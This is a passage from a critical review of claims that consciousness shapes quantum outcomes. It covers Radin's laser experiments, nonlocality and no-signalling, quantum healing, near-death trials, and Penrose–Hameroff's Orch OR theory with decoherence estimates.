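If observation makes no difference and the statistical model is right, a trend that strong would occur about once in 17 trillion experiments. Even a million independent attempts would raise the probability of finding one only to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The trend is therefore not due to luck, and it is hardly due to trying many analyses and reporting the best one, which is the usual complaint about exploratory analysis.

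However, the p-value is only as reliable as the statistical model used to calculate it. Most simple tests treat readings as independent, but the brightness of a laser spot drifts, so neighbouring readings tend to be similar. A p-value of 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to about 7.5 standard deviations. If an analysis treated every reading as independent when they actually moved together in groups of 25, the data would contain only one twenty-fifth as much independent information as assumed, and the correct figure would be 7.5/√25, or 1.5 standard deviations. Results that large occur by chance about 13% of the time. This example illustrates how sensitive such p-values are to the assumption of independence, but it does not show that Radin's analysis made this error.

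Some of his results are evidence against a general fault of this kind. The same analysis showed no trend when participants were not observing (p = 0.77) and none in recordings made with nobody present, though a fault in the statistics should have affected those recordings too.

A physical disturbance that accompanies observation is harder to exclude. A person who concentrates on a device may lean closer, breathe differently or hold still for longer. Changes in the laser's overall power would affect both parts of the pattern equally, but a tiny shift in alignment could dim one more than the other. Radin discusses environmental explanations. A p-value cannot distinguish such a disturbance from an effect of consciousness, because it measures only how unlikely such data would be by chance alone.

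In 2011, an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Walleczek and von Stillfried recall that the effect was about six standard deviations and had remained stable over several years of measurements. Because the result was so important, the researchers asked for further checks, and eventually found a small fault in the equipment. Collecting more data with the same equipment would have made the p-value smaller without correcting the error.

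The next step is to preregister the exact analysis that produced the 2025 trend and apply it to new data, preferably in another laboratory. IONS has begun collecting new data through its *Noetic Adventure* experiment, which is open to any adult with a computer or phone, takes ten minutes, and can be repeated as often as participants like. Repeated sessions are not a problem if the plan states in advance when data collection ends and how to treat several sessions by one person. Without such rules, people who feel they are doing well may contribute more data than those who give up.

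### Human viewers, AI viewers and old recordings

In September 2026, IONS announced an experiment that separates the viewer from the equipment altogether. Aroa (2026) explains in *Does the Mind Shape Reality?* that the team sent a very stable laser beam through a grating, which splits the light into separate spots, and recorded the brightness of two of them. The team wanted to know whether a recording stays in a superposition until someone looks at it. The title of the accompanying paper describes a preregistered test with human and artificial intelligence observers and calls it "retrocausal", meaning that a later event influences an earlier one. According to the announcement, the experiment suggests that consciousness may be the missing piece of the measurement problem and that its influence might reach backwards in time.

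Recording the light before anyone views the data improves the experiment by removing most concerns about physical interference, since a viewer's body heat, leaning or breathing cannot alter an existing recording. Comparing human viewers with AI is also sensible in principle, because both can receive identical data.

The hypothesis that consciousness causes collapse does not predict a difference between files opened by people and files opened by an AI without consciousness. When a person opens a file, its brightness is settled with the probabilities given by the Born rule. If the AI opens it, the superposition lasts until a person reads the AI's report, and her mind then settles the brightness with the same probabilities. If the files opened by people were dimmer on average, that would violate the Born rule, which von Neumann and Wigner both relied on.

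A simple test could also challenge the claim that later viewing affects earlier recordings. A computer could measure each file overnight, without reporting the result, and then give the bright files to people and the dim ones to the AI. If viewing by people makes recordings dimmer, that effect would conflict with the computer's rule, and the two could not both hold. An easier first step would be for an outside laboratory to keep a locked copy of the recordings, assign the viewers at random afterwards, and run the preregistered analysis itself.

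## From entanglement to telepathy and healing

Radin looked for an effect of attention on a beam of light. Other writers have argued, without doing such an experiment, that physicists have already found a link between distant things through which telepathy and healing by thought could work. They call this link "nonlocal", a word they took from discussions of Bell's theorem about entangled particles.

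### What Bell ruled out

The entangled pair in the first section had weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Equal weights make the arithmetic easier:

(|up⟩|up⟩ + |down⟩|down⟩)/√2

Suppose a physicist in Geneva has one particle and her colleague in Sydney has the other. Each gets "up" half the time. If their magnets point the same way, vertical or sideways or anywhere between, their results always match. If one magnet is tilted by an angle θ from the other, quantum theory predicts that the results match with probability cos²(θ/2).

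David Mermin devised a simple way to show that the particles do not leave their source with matching lists of answers, like a pair of gloves. Each physicist chooses at random among three directions, 120 degrees apart. If the particles carried lists, both lists would have to be the same, with one answer for each direction, because equal directions always give equal results. With three directions and only two possible answers, at least two entries on any list agree. The results should therefore match at least a third of the time when the physicists choose different directions. Quantum theory predicts that they match cos²(60°), or 25%, of the time.

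John Clauser and Stuart Freedman carried out the first test of this kind at Berkeley in 1972, using photons. By 2015 several groups had repeated it with detectors so far apart that no signal, even at the speed of light, could have passed between them in time to affect the results. The results agree with quantum theory, and Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work.

The experiments show that at least one assumption behind the lists is false. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, the false assumption is that a result in Sydney does not depend on what happens in Geneva, and in many worlds it is that each test has a single result. Physicists call the correlations nonlocal in either case, so the word does not imply that anything travelled between the cities.

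The popular reading is that everything is connected, minds included. All matter was close together in the early universe, the argument runs, so all of it must still be entangled. It is true that most objects are entangled with their surroundings. But entanglement becomes harder to detect as it spreads. If a third particle joins the pair, the state is

(|up⟩|up⟩|up⟩ + |down⟩|down⟩|down⟩)/√2

Any two of the three still match in a vertical test, but in a sideways test they now match only half the time, as gloves would. Only a joint test of all three would reveal the entanglement. Two brains entangled with each other and with everything around them would therefore behave like unentangled brains in any test anyone could carry out.

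### Why no message gets through

Even a perfectly isolated pair cannot carry a message. Suppose the physicist in Geneva does whatever she likes to her particle. She may rotate it, test it or leave it alone. Her action turns |up⟩ into some state |a⟩ and |down⟩ into some state |b⟩, where a and b include any instrument she uses. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the joint state becomes

(|a⟩|up⟩ + |b⟩|down⟩)/√2

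The density matrix for the particle in Sydney, worked out as it was for the electron and the air molecule, is

| | up | down |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 0.5 | 0.5 × s |
| **down** | 0.5 × s | 0.5 |

Here s is the overlap of a and b. The overlap of |up⟩ and |down⟩ is 0, and the Schrödinger equation never changes the overlap of two states. So s is 0 whatever she does, and her colleague's results stay 50–50 in every direction.

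Collapse makes no difference. If she tests her particle vertically, his becomes |up⟩ half the time and |down⟩ half the time. With his magnet at an angle θ, he gets "up" with probability cos²(θ/2) in the first case and sin²(θ/2) in the second. These add up to 1, so the average is one half. If she tests her particle sideways in Geneva, his becomes |right⟩ or |left⟩, and the average is again one half. Her choice of test doesn't change his odds, as the no-signalling theorem states. The two physicists discover the correlation only when they compare notes, for instance by telephone.

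The theorem excludes any influence that a person could use at will, though it allows others, such as the one in de Broglie–Bohm theory. In a typical telepathy experiment, one person looks at a card drawn at random and another, in a different room, guesses the card. If the guesses match the cards more often than chance allows, the guesser is receiving information about the draw, and a long enough series would convey a message. Since entanglement cannot carry a message, good evidence for telepathy would be evidence against entanglement as its explanation.

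Some parapsychologists reply that telepathy is a correlation in which nobody sends anything. This is consistent with the theorem, but then neither person can learn from the other which card came up, and that was what needed explaining.

### The Fundamental Fysiks Group

In May 1975 Elizabeth Rauscher and George Weissmann, then graduate students at Berkeley, started the Fundamental Fysiks Group, an informal discussion group on the meaning of quantum theory. Attendees included Clauser, Henry Stapp, Fritjof Capra, Nick Herbert, Jack Sarfatti and Fred Alan Wolf. Several members hoped that Bell's theorem would explain psychic phenomena.

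One phenomenon they had in mind was "remote viewing", in which a person in a laboratory tries to draw a place that someone else is visiting. American intelligence agencies had been paying for experiments on it at the Stanford Research Institute since 1972. Members of the group acted as the project's theorists, and in 1975 they tried to reproduce its results. Independent judges compared the drawings with the places, and the matches were not statistically significant. One participant did produce detailed descriptions of places other than the right one, but this is weak evidence for remote viewing, because a description that misses one target will often fit another.

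Philippe Eberhard, a member of the group, published a general proof of no-signalling in 1978. Herbert kept looking for a way round it, and in 1981 he thought he had found one. His device, FLASH, used photons and a laser, but the idea is easier to follow with spins.

1. The sender in Geneva tests her particle either vertically or sideways. Her choice is the message.
2. The particle in Sydney is then |up⟩ or |down⟩ in the first case, and |right⟩ or |left⟩ in the second.
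3. Before testing it, the receiver puts it through an amplifier that makes, say, 100 copies.
4. He tests all the copies vertically. If she chose vertical, they all agree. If she chose sideways, about half come out up and half down.

One particle could not tell him which test she chose, but 100 copies could, and instantly. The flaw is in the copying. Suppose a machine copies |up⟩ and |down⟩ perfectly:

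|up⟩|blank⟩ → |up⟩|up⟩

|down⟩|blank⟩ → |down⟩|down⟩

Since |right⟩ is (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2, linearity fixes what the machine does to it:

|right⟩|blank⟩ → (|up⟩|up⟩ + |down⟩|down⟩)/√2

Two real copies would be in the state |right⟩|right⟩, which also contains the terms |up⟩|down⟩ and |down⟩|up⟩. The machine instead produces an entangled pair without those terms. If it makes 100 "copies", they all agree in a vertical test even when the sender chose sideways, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's choice.

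William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published this result, the no-cloning theorem, in 1982, and Dennis Dieks published it independently the same year. Asher Peres, who had refereed Herbert's paper, later wrote that he knew it was wrong but recommended publishing it anyway because he expected finding the error to lead to progress, which it did. The theorem now helps protect secret keys sent by quantum cryptography, since an eavesdropper cannot copy the particles and send the originals on undisturbed.

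The historian David Kaiser drew a broader conclusion from this episode in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011). He argued that the group revived a philosophical style of physics that had declined during the Cold War, and that it rescued Bell's theorem from neglect, which helped found the field of quantum information. Silvan Schweber, a physicist and historian, thought Kaiser exaggerated, and pointed out that Clauser and others had worked on Bell's theorem before the group existed. James Park had also proved a version of the no-cloning theorem in 1970, though hardly anyone noticed. Kaiser's case seems strongest for Herbert, whose machine gave people a reason to care about copying quantum states. Herbert deserves credit for stating his mistake clearly enough for others to find it, but this doesn't support claims about remote viewing.

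### Capra's parallels

The group's most widely read member never proposed a device. In *The Tao of Physics* (1975), Capra, a particle physicist, set remarks by physicists beside passages from Hindu, Buddhist and Taoist writings and found the same view of the world in both. For example, he compared entanglement with the mystics' experience that all things are one, and Bohr's idea that position and momentum are complementary with the Chinese pair of yin and yang. (Bohr had himself put the yin-yang symbol on his coat of arms.)

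Arguments from resemblance can be good. Linguists infer that Latin and English have a common ancestor from pairs such as *pater* and "father", *piscis* and "fish", *pes* and "foot". A single pair would prove nothing, but the same correspondence between *p* and *f* recurs across many words, and linguists can use it to predict new pairs. Capra's parallels come with no such rule. The uncertainty relation sets a lower limit of ħ/2 on the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum. Nobody can derive a number from yin and yang, or derive anything in the Taoist texts from ħ/2. Capra could also choose his passages from more than two thousand years of writing by people who disagreed with one another, usually in translations whose English words already suggested a likeness.

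One of Capra's favourite comparisons shows how little his case depended on the physics. He admired the "bootstrap" theory of Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley, in which no particle is more basic than any other and each consists of all the rest. He likened it to a Buddhist image of a net of jewels in which every jewel reflects all the others. When his book came out, most physicists were abandoning the bootstrap for quarks, which are more basic than the particles they make up. If the likeness had been evidence for the Buddhist view, the success of quarks should have been evidence against it. Hardly any Buddhist would accept that conclusion or have reason to.

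Capra thought that science and mysticism were complementary and that neither could be derived from the other. If so, the parallels between them are harmless illustrations. He claimed more in *The Turning Point* (1982), where he wrote that an observer's conscious decision about how to look at an electron partly determines its properties. However, the electron is affected by the direction of the measuring magnet, which a coin toss can set as well as a decision can.

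### Quantum healing

Deepak Chopra, an endocrinologist who had taken up Transcendental Meditation and traditional Indian medicine, applied quantum vocabulary to healing. *Quantum Healing* (1989) starts with cancer patients whose recovery their doctors had not expected. Chopra reported that such patients have a sudden change of awareness just before the cure, and compared this to a quantum jump. He has described the treatment as healing "the bodymind from a quantum level", through a shift in "fields of energy information".

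| Term | In physics | In quantum healing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | The smallest amount in which something comes, such as the energy an atom absorbs from light | A deep level at which mind and body are the same thing |
| Quantum jump | A change in an atom from one energy level to another, with a probability that the theory supplies | A sudden recovery that medicine has not explained |
| Field | A quantity with a value at every place and an equation for how it changes | An intelligence that runs through the body |
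| Observation | An interaction that registers a result | Attention that changes what it is directed at |
| Nonlocal | Correlated in a way that no lists of answers can explain | Present everywhere, free of the body's limits |

Each term in the right-hand column lacks the part that let physicists calculate something. The scale is also far larger. A quantum jump alters one atom, whereas a one-gram tumour contains about a billion cells, each with some hundred trillion atoms.

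To explain how attention could cure cancer, Chopra would need to identify which particles are involved, what attention does to them and how that kills a cancer cell. Eccles and Beck at least named a synapse, an electron and a barrier. Chopra instead offered stories of recovery, which leave out patients who felt certain they would recover but died before they could describe their change of awareness. In rare cases tumours shrink without treatment, but this does not show that a thought shrank them.

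The mind affects the body. Expecting relief can reduce pain, and prolonged stress alters hormones and the immune system. Physiologists explain these effects by nerves and chemical messengers, and calling them quantum adds nothing to the explanation. Quantum theory is also unnecessary for testing whether meditation helps people with cancer, which researchers can do with a clinical trial.

In a 2007 television interview, Chopra told the biologist Richard Dawkins that his use of "quantum" was a metaphor. That answers the charge of bad physics, but a metaphor drawn from physics gives a treatment no scientific authority. The physicist Brian Cox has argued that borrowing the authority of physics in this way does harm because it discourages people from using conventional medicine.

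### Clinical death

Chopra went further in 2012, when he and Stuart Hameroff suggested that the quantum information in a dying brain might survive outside it as a "quantum soul". They joined an existing literature on near-death experiences, which people sometimes report after being revived from cardiac arrest. In *Non-local consciousness* (2013), the Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel concludes from such reports that people can sometimes experience what he calls non-local consciousness apart from the body. An advocacy page, NDERF's *Non-Local Consciousness and the Near-death Experience*, presents quantum mechanics as a highly persuasive argument for this and cites Fred Alan Wolf of the Fysiks group. These claims use "nonlocal" in a different sense from Bell's theorem, which concerns correlations between measurements and has no bearing on whether a mind can exist outside its brain.

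Another argument starts from how common the experiences are. In *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?*, Wahbeh, Radin and colleagues (2022) reason that such experiences would be widespread if consciousness were nonlocal, and they cite surveys with rates from 10% to 97%. But coincidence, dreams and faulty memory would also make them widespread. Laboratory evidence would be more useful, but in *Beyond self, time, and space*, a review that takes the idea seriously, Wittmann (2026) concedes that the effects are small and have not replicated consistently.

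The timing of near-death experiences is crucial. *Near death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain* (2025) argues that they probably occur while the patient is unresponsive, rather than before or after. Researchers can check this by presenting something during resuscitation and asking survivors about it later. Sam Parnia's team did this in the AWARE II study, using hidden images and sounds. *Comments on the Results of the AWARE II Study* (Agudo, Fulco and Rivas, 2024) reports that the team interviewed 28 survivors. Six reported near-death experiences, and none of those six explicitly recalled an image or a sound.

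*Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death* (Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Innovation* in March 2026, describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Britain and Spain. Of 2,418 patients whose hearts stopped, 677 survived, and the analysis covers 142 of them. In November 2026, websites reported the trial as a success. Müller (2026), in *Experimente liefern Hinweise für Wahrnehmung während des klinischen Todes*, presented it to German readers as evidence of perception during clinical death, while Worrall (2026), in *Quantum Absurdity*, ridiculed it.

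Two minutes after a patient's heart stopped, a laptop beside them began to play 20-second sounds. An IBM quantum computer chose the sounds using ten qubits (its basic units, each of which gives 0 or 1 when measured). Each 1 meant that a sound would play. Survivors later listened to ten sounds, five of which had supposedly played, and said which ones they recognized. Guessing would give an average of five correct answers.

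| Group | Patients | Sounds | Qubits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | Rain, wind, birdsong and the like | Entangled | 6.68 |
| B | 49 | Newly composed melodies | Entangled | 6.00 |
| C | 46 | The same melodies | Independent | 4.94 |

The fair comparison is between B and C, which heard the same kind of sound. A standard test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

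The sounds came from a loudspeaker in the room, so a patient who recognized them may simply have heard them, and the recognition does not show that anything nonlocal happened. Chest compressions move some blood to the brain, and Escolà-Gascón and colleagues themselves cite recordings of organized brain activity during resuscitation, though they made no systematic brain recordings of their own. Patients qualified if their hearts had stopped for as little as two minutes, but five sounds would have continued until more than three and a half minutes after the arrest, so some patients may have heard the last ones after their hearts had started beating again.

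Entanglement could not have reached the patient either. Measuring the qubits produced a list of 0s and 1s, and the laptop played ordinary recordings according to it. In the accepted manuscript, Escolà-Gascón and colleagues agree that the sounds had no quantum properties, but propose that patients responded to a pattern that entanglement had left in the list.

The stated rule does not produce the five played sounds that the scoring assumes. The ten entangled qubits were in a larger version of the three-particle state above, so they should all come out as 0 or all as 1. Escolà-Gascón and colleagues added small rotations to prevent this, but they report a maximum of 9 degrees for the entangled state, so each result flips with a probability of at most 0.6%. All ten would still agree at least 94% of the time, and the laptop would then play either every sound or none. Even independent qubits give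 exactly five 1s only 25% of the time.

The number of sounds played matters because people may tend to say yes. Someone who picks seven of the ten sounds at random scores 5 on average if five had been played, 7 if all ten had, and 3 if none had. If patients who received no sounds dropped out of the sample, this tendency alone could raise an entangled group's average well above 5. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published design does not rule it out.

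The statistic that is supposed to detect the quantum effect cannot do so. For group A it is

Q = 0.372 × (1 + 0.170 × 0.9997 × 4 × 0.5001) = 0.4985

The 0.372 measures how far the patients' answers follow common patterns, and the 0.170 measures how much the three groups' scores differ. The other two decimals describe the quantum computer. If groups A and B had done better because their loudspeakers were louder, the formula would have given the same Q. Both entangled groups easily pass the 0.392 needed for significance at the 1% level, but only when the factor in brackets is included.

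The controls for bias are no stronger. Escolà-Gascón and colleagues argue that expectation cannot explain the scores because the results of groups A and B overlap heavily, but two groups with the same bias would also overlap. They did not register their plan publicly, and they share the data only on request.

Their abstract says that consciousness may persist after clinical death, "quantum bound, detectable, and not yet defeated". The accepted manuscript, however, describes the quantum account as provisional and allows that non-quantum processes could have produced the same results.

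A better experiment could easily separate the two. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state, but anyone can copy a list of 0s and 1s. Researchers could use each list from the entangled qubits for two patients, sending it straight from the quantum computer to one laptop and typing it by hand into the other. If both patients did equally well, an ordinary computer could supply the lists, and entanglement would not be part of the explanation.

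## The brain as a quantum device

The hospital trial tried to detect a quantum influence on a dying brain from a computer beside the bed. Other researchers think that the brain itself produces quantum effects and that thought or experience depends on them. Thought trivially depends on quantum mechanics, as all chemistry does. The strong claim is that superpositions or entangled states in the brain last long enough, and involve enough matter, to contribute to thought or produce experience.

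The strong claim is not absurd, since living things may sometimes exploit quantum effects. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, point to reports of such effects in photosynthesis and in birds' magnetic sense. But in the review *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), sceptical physicists consider large-scale quantum states in the brain very implausible because of decoherence.

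A quantum theory of consciousness needs evidence that a quantum effect occurs in living neurons, that it changes what the neurons do, and that experience depends on it. Most experiments cited in favour of such theories are relevant to only one of these points.

### Penrose and Gödel

Mathematical logic led Roger Penrose to study the brain. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that human understanding can do something that no computer program can. He defends the same view in *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation posted in November 2026 by FQxI, an institute that funds research on the foundations of physics.

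Penrose's argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules so explicit that a machine can check any proof. For every such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, Penrose applied this result to mathematicians.

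1. Suppose that a program F can establish every truth of arithmetic that human mathematicians can.
2. Mathematicians can see that F's methods are reliable, because those methods are their own.
3. So they can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. So mathematicians can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Most logicians who have written about the argument reject the second step. Gödel proved that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than F, a mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. If F describes everything that goes on in a mathematician's head, it may be too long for her to read, let alone check.

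Mathematicians can also be wrong about their own methods. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms from which he derived arithmetic were laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Penrose replied that mathematicians correct such errors and that he was concerned with what they can establish in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he added a version of his argument in which a mathematician only supposes that she is F and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers answered that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound, and that any reasoner with that certainty would reach it, whether machine or not.

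Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not think his theorem proved it.

Penrose's conclusion is also hard to test. Some program can print any finite list of theorems, so the theorems people have proved can't show that human mathematical ability exceeds that of every program. The argument also concerns mathematical understanding, but a dog in pain is presumably conscious without understanding any theorem.

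### From Gödel to gravity

Penrose reasoned that if thought is non-computable, the physics of the brain must be non-computable too. Known physics seems to be computable, since a computer with enough time can solve the Schrödinger equation to any desired accuracy and can imitate random collapse with a random-number generator. He therefore looked for new physics in collapse, where quantum theory has a gap.

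Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse. According to Einstein's theory, mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two places would therefore produce a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes, and there is no exact way to match up points or moments between them. Penrose argued that this makes the superposition unstable, like a radioactive nucleus. Its average lifetime is roughly

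τ ≈ ħ/E

where E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached a similar formula earlier. Because E grows with the mass involved, an electron could stay in a superposition for longer than the age of the universe, while a cat would collapse almost at once.

The formula lets Penrose describe collapse as a physical process that needs no observer, but it does not imply that thought is non-computable. The value of ħ/E is itself easy to compute, so he had to add the conjecture that the *outcome* of a collapse is neither computable nor purely random. Non-computability alone would not be enough for understanding, either. An endless series of fair coin tosses, for example, involves no understanding, yet it is almost certain to be non-computable.

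### Twenty-five milliseconds

Stuart Hameroff suggested that the collapses might happen in the brain's microtubules. These are hollow cylinders of the protein tubulin, about 24 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, that help cells keep their shape and move material around. According to Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction), many tubulins enter a joint superposition of two shapes. Processes in the cell "orchestrate" this superposition until it collapses under gravity, and the collapse is a moment of experience. This reverses Wigner's theory, in which experience causes the collapse.

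Penrose and Hameroff originally took the interval between moments to be 25 milliseconds, to match electrical rhythms in the brain at about 40 cycles per second. The energy this requires is

E ≈ ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules

This value of E is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. E measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ gravitationally, so the brain does not have to supply it. Ma and Wang report that it corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, out of some 10¹⁹ in the brain. A faster collapse needs proportionally more tubulins.

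| Collapse time | Energy E (joules) | Tubulins in superposition | Share of the brain's tubulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁹ | One ten-billionth |
| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | Two billionths |
| 10⁻⁷ seconds | 10⁻²⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.05% |
| 10⁻¹² seconds | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10²⁰ | 50 times the total |

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose adopted a collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, partly because a superposition is easier to maintain for a shorter time. They suggested that slightly different microtubule frequencies produce slow beats, like two guitar strings that are nearly in tune, and that these beats account for the brain's slower rhythms. Ma and Wang consider coherence times down to 10⁻¹² seconds feasible for Orch OR. But under the theory's own formula, a collapse that fast would require far more tubulin than a brain contains.

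### The search under the mountain

The energy E also depends on how concentrated the mass is. For point particles, E would be infinite and collapse would be instantaneous, so every version of the theory spreads each particle's mass over some distance R₀. Penrose suggested using the distance over which a nucleus in the material is spread out, which leaves no adjustable parameter.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, tested this idea in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks most cosmic rays. They did not put anything heavy into a superposition. They used Diósi's equation for how collapse proceeds, in which collapse constantly jostles all particles, and jostled charges give off faint radiation. A smaller R₀ means more radiation. For their germanium detector, which ran for about 62 days, the expected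 number of extra photons is

(1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³)/R₀³

Penrose's prescription gives an R₀ of about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for germanium, which implies about 144,000 photons. The detector recorded 576 in the analysed energy range, and ordinary radioactivity accounted for about 506 of those. The remaining 70 or so are not compelling evidence of anything, and are far fewer than the predicted 144,000. To be consistent with this result, R₀ would have to be at least ten times larger than Penrose's value.

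Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) review the later searches in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* The strongest, with the XENONnT dark-matter detector, requires R₀ to be above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Curceanu and colleagues also complain that people have shortened "the parameter-free version is ruled out" to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". The searches have not ruled out Diósi's equation with a large enough R₀, or modified equations that produce less high-energy radiation. Penrose's lifetime formula remains untested, because he never supplied an equation for the process and his argument predicts no radiation.

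The limits do pose a problem for Orch OR if its supporters adopt Diósi's equation. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins assumes that the mass is concentrated in atomic nuclei, which are only a few times 10⁻¹⁵ metres across. An R₀ above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres is wider than the gaps between atoms in a protein, so tubulin would count as a smooth lump. The energy per tubulin would then fall from about 10⁻⁴³ to about 10⁻⁴⁸ joules, and a 25-millisecond collapse would require roughly 10¹⁵ tubulins. Supporters can avoid this by keeping Penrose's formula without Diósi's equation, but then they have no account of how the collapse happens.

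### How long a superposition could last

Even if gravity causes collapse, Orch OR works only if the surroundings do not destroy the superposition first. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a superposition in the brain would last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that is both firing and not firing has about a million ions in two places at once. If any one of them collides with a water molecule, the collision reveals which side of the membrane the ion is on and destroys the superposition. One ion would stay in superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a million ions would stay in superposition for about a millionth of that time, or 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

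For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink of electric charge in a superposition of two places along the tube and calculated how soon the difference would affect the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that this was not their model. They agreed with him about neurons, which do not need to be in superposition in Orch OR, but recalculated the figure for microtubules.

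| Estimate | What is in superposition | How long it lasts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | A kink of charge in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, shielded by a gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had tested a different model. They replaced his net charge with the weaker electrical effect of a protein that is positive at one end and negative at the other, and they accounted for how water weakens electric forces. But most of the increase in their calculated coherence time comes from the distance between the two superposed positions. Tegmark used 24 nanometres, and they used roughly the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller.

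That choice is hard to defend. Atoms in a warm protein jiggle over distances tens of thousands of times greater than the width of a nucleus, so it is unclear how such a small displacement could affect a neuron. Hagan and colleagues themselves assume that a change of shape moves tubulin's mass by a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or about a quarter of a nanometre. With that separation, their corrected time falls below a billionth of a second.

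Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is too short by a factor of 250 to match the original 25 milliseconds. To reach 25 milliseconds, Hagan and colleagues assumed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds the microtubules and orders the water around them, so that ions that would disturb the quantum state stay ten times further away. They proposed that the gel then liquefies, which lets the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell. Such gels do form in neurons, but Hagan and colleagues did not measure whether the gel protects a quantum state.

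They also noticed that Tegmark's equation makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists find in the laboratory. This is a fair criticism, but their own corrected equation depends on temperature in the same way, so their figures are equally open to doubt. A later recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, obtained 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds depending on the model. This spread suggests that measurements would be more useful than further estimates.

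Tegmark also argued more generally that if different experiences correspond to different patterns of neural firing, a well-shielded quantum system elsewhere in the brain would lose its coherence as soon as it affected the neurons. Orch OR answers this by having the quantum system alternate between isolation and communication, but this allows only the results of the quantum process, not its superpositions, to reach the rest of the brain.

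### Light in microtubules

Some measurements do show quantum behaviour in microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it a few billionths of a second later. In one experiment, researchers in Princeton shone ultraviolet light on microtubules in solution and found that the absorbed energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, further than they expected from hopping between tryptophans. Anaesthetics shortened the distance. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distances as 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane, a reduction of 12–15%.

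In 2024 another group reported superradiance in large networks of tryptophan. In superradiance, many molecules share one excitation and emit light together, and so emit it faster. Ma and Wang treat both results as evidence that quantum coherence is feasible in microtubules, but note that the work used material outside a living brain.

These experiments test whether a quantum effect can occur in a component of neurons, not whether it changes what a neuron does. The energy travels less than the length of one tubulin, which is 8 nanometres, and a living brain contains very little ultraviolet light. Orch OR also requires a superposition of proteins in two shapes, whereas the effect is a shared excitation of electrons. A gravitational collapse within 10⁻⁸ seconds would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, but the superradiance result concerns tens of thousands of tryptophans, and each tubulin has several.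 Anaesthetics dissolve in the oily pockets of many proteins, and a molecule that lodges near a tryptophan can alter how the tryptophan passes on energy without that change having anything to do with consciousness.

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan has reported that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles per second, and that driving these resonances in cultured neurons alters their firing. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be evidence that microtubules affect neural function. But classical objects such as tuning forks also resonate, so resonance alone is not evidence of quantum effects.

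### Eight rats

Supporters of Orch OR rely heavily on evidence from anaesthesia. Anaesthetics remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity intact, and the better they dissolve in oil, the stronger they are. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* argues that no known receptor fully explains how they work, which leaves open the possibility that they act on microtubules.

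*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a cancer drug that binds to and stabilizes microtubules. The researchers placed eight male rats in isoflurane gas and timed how long each took to lose the ability to turn over when laid on its back. After an injection of the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016). The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

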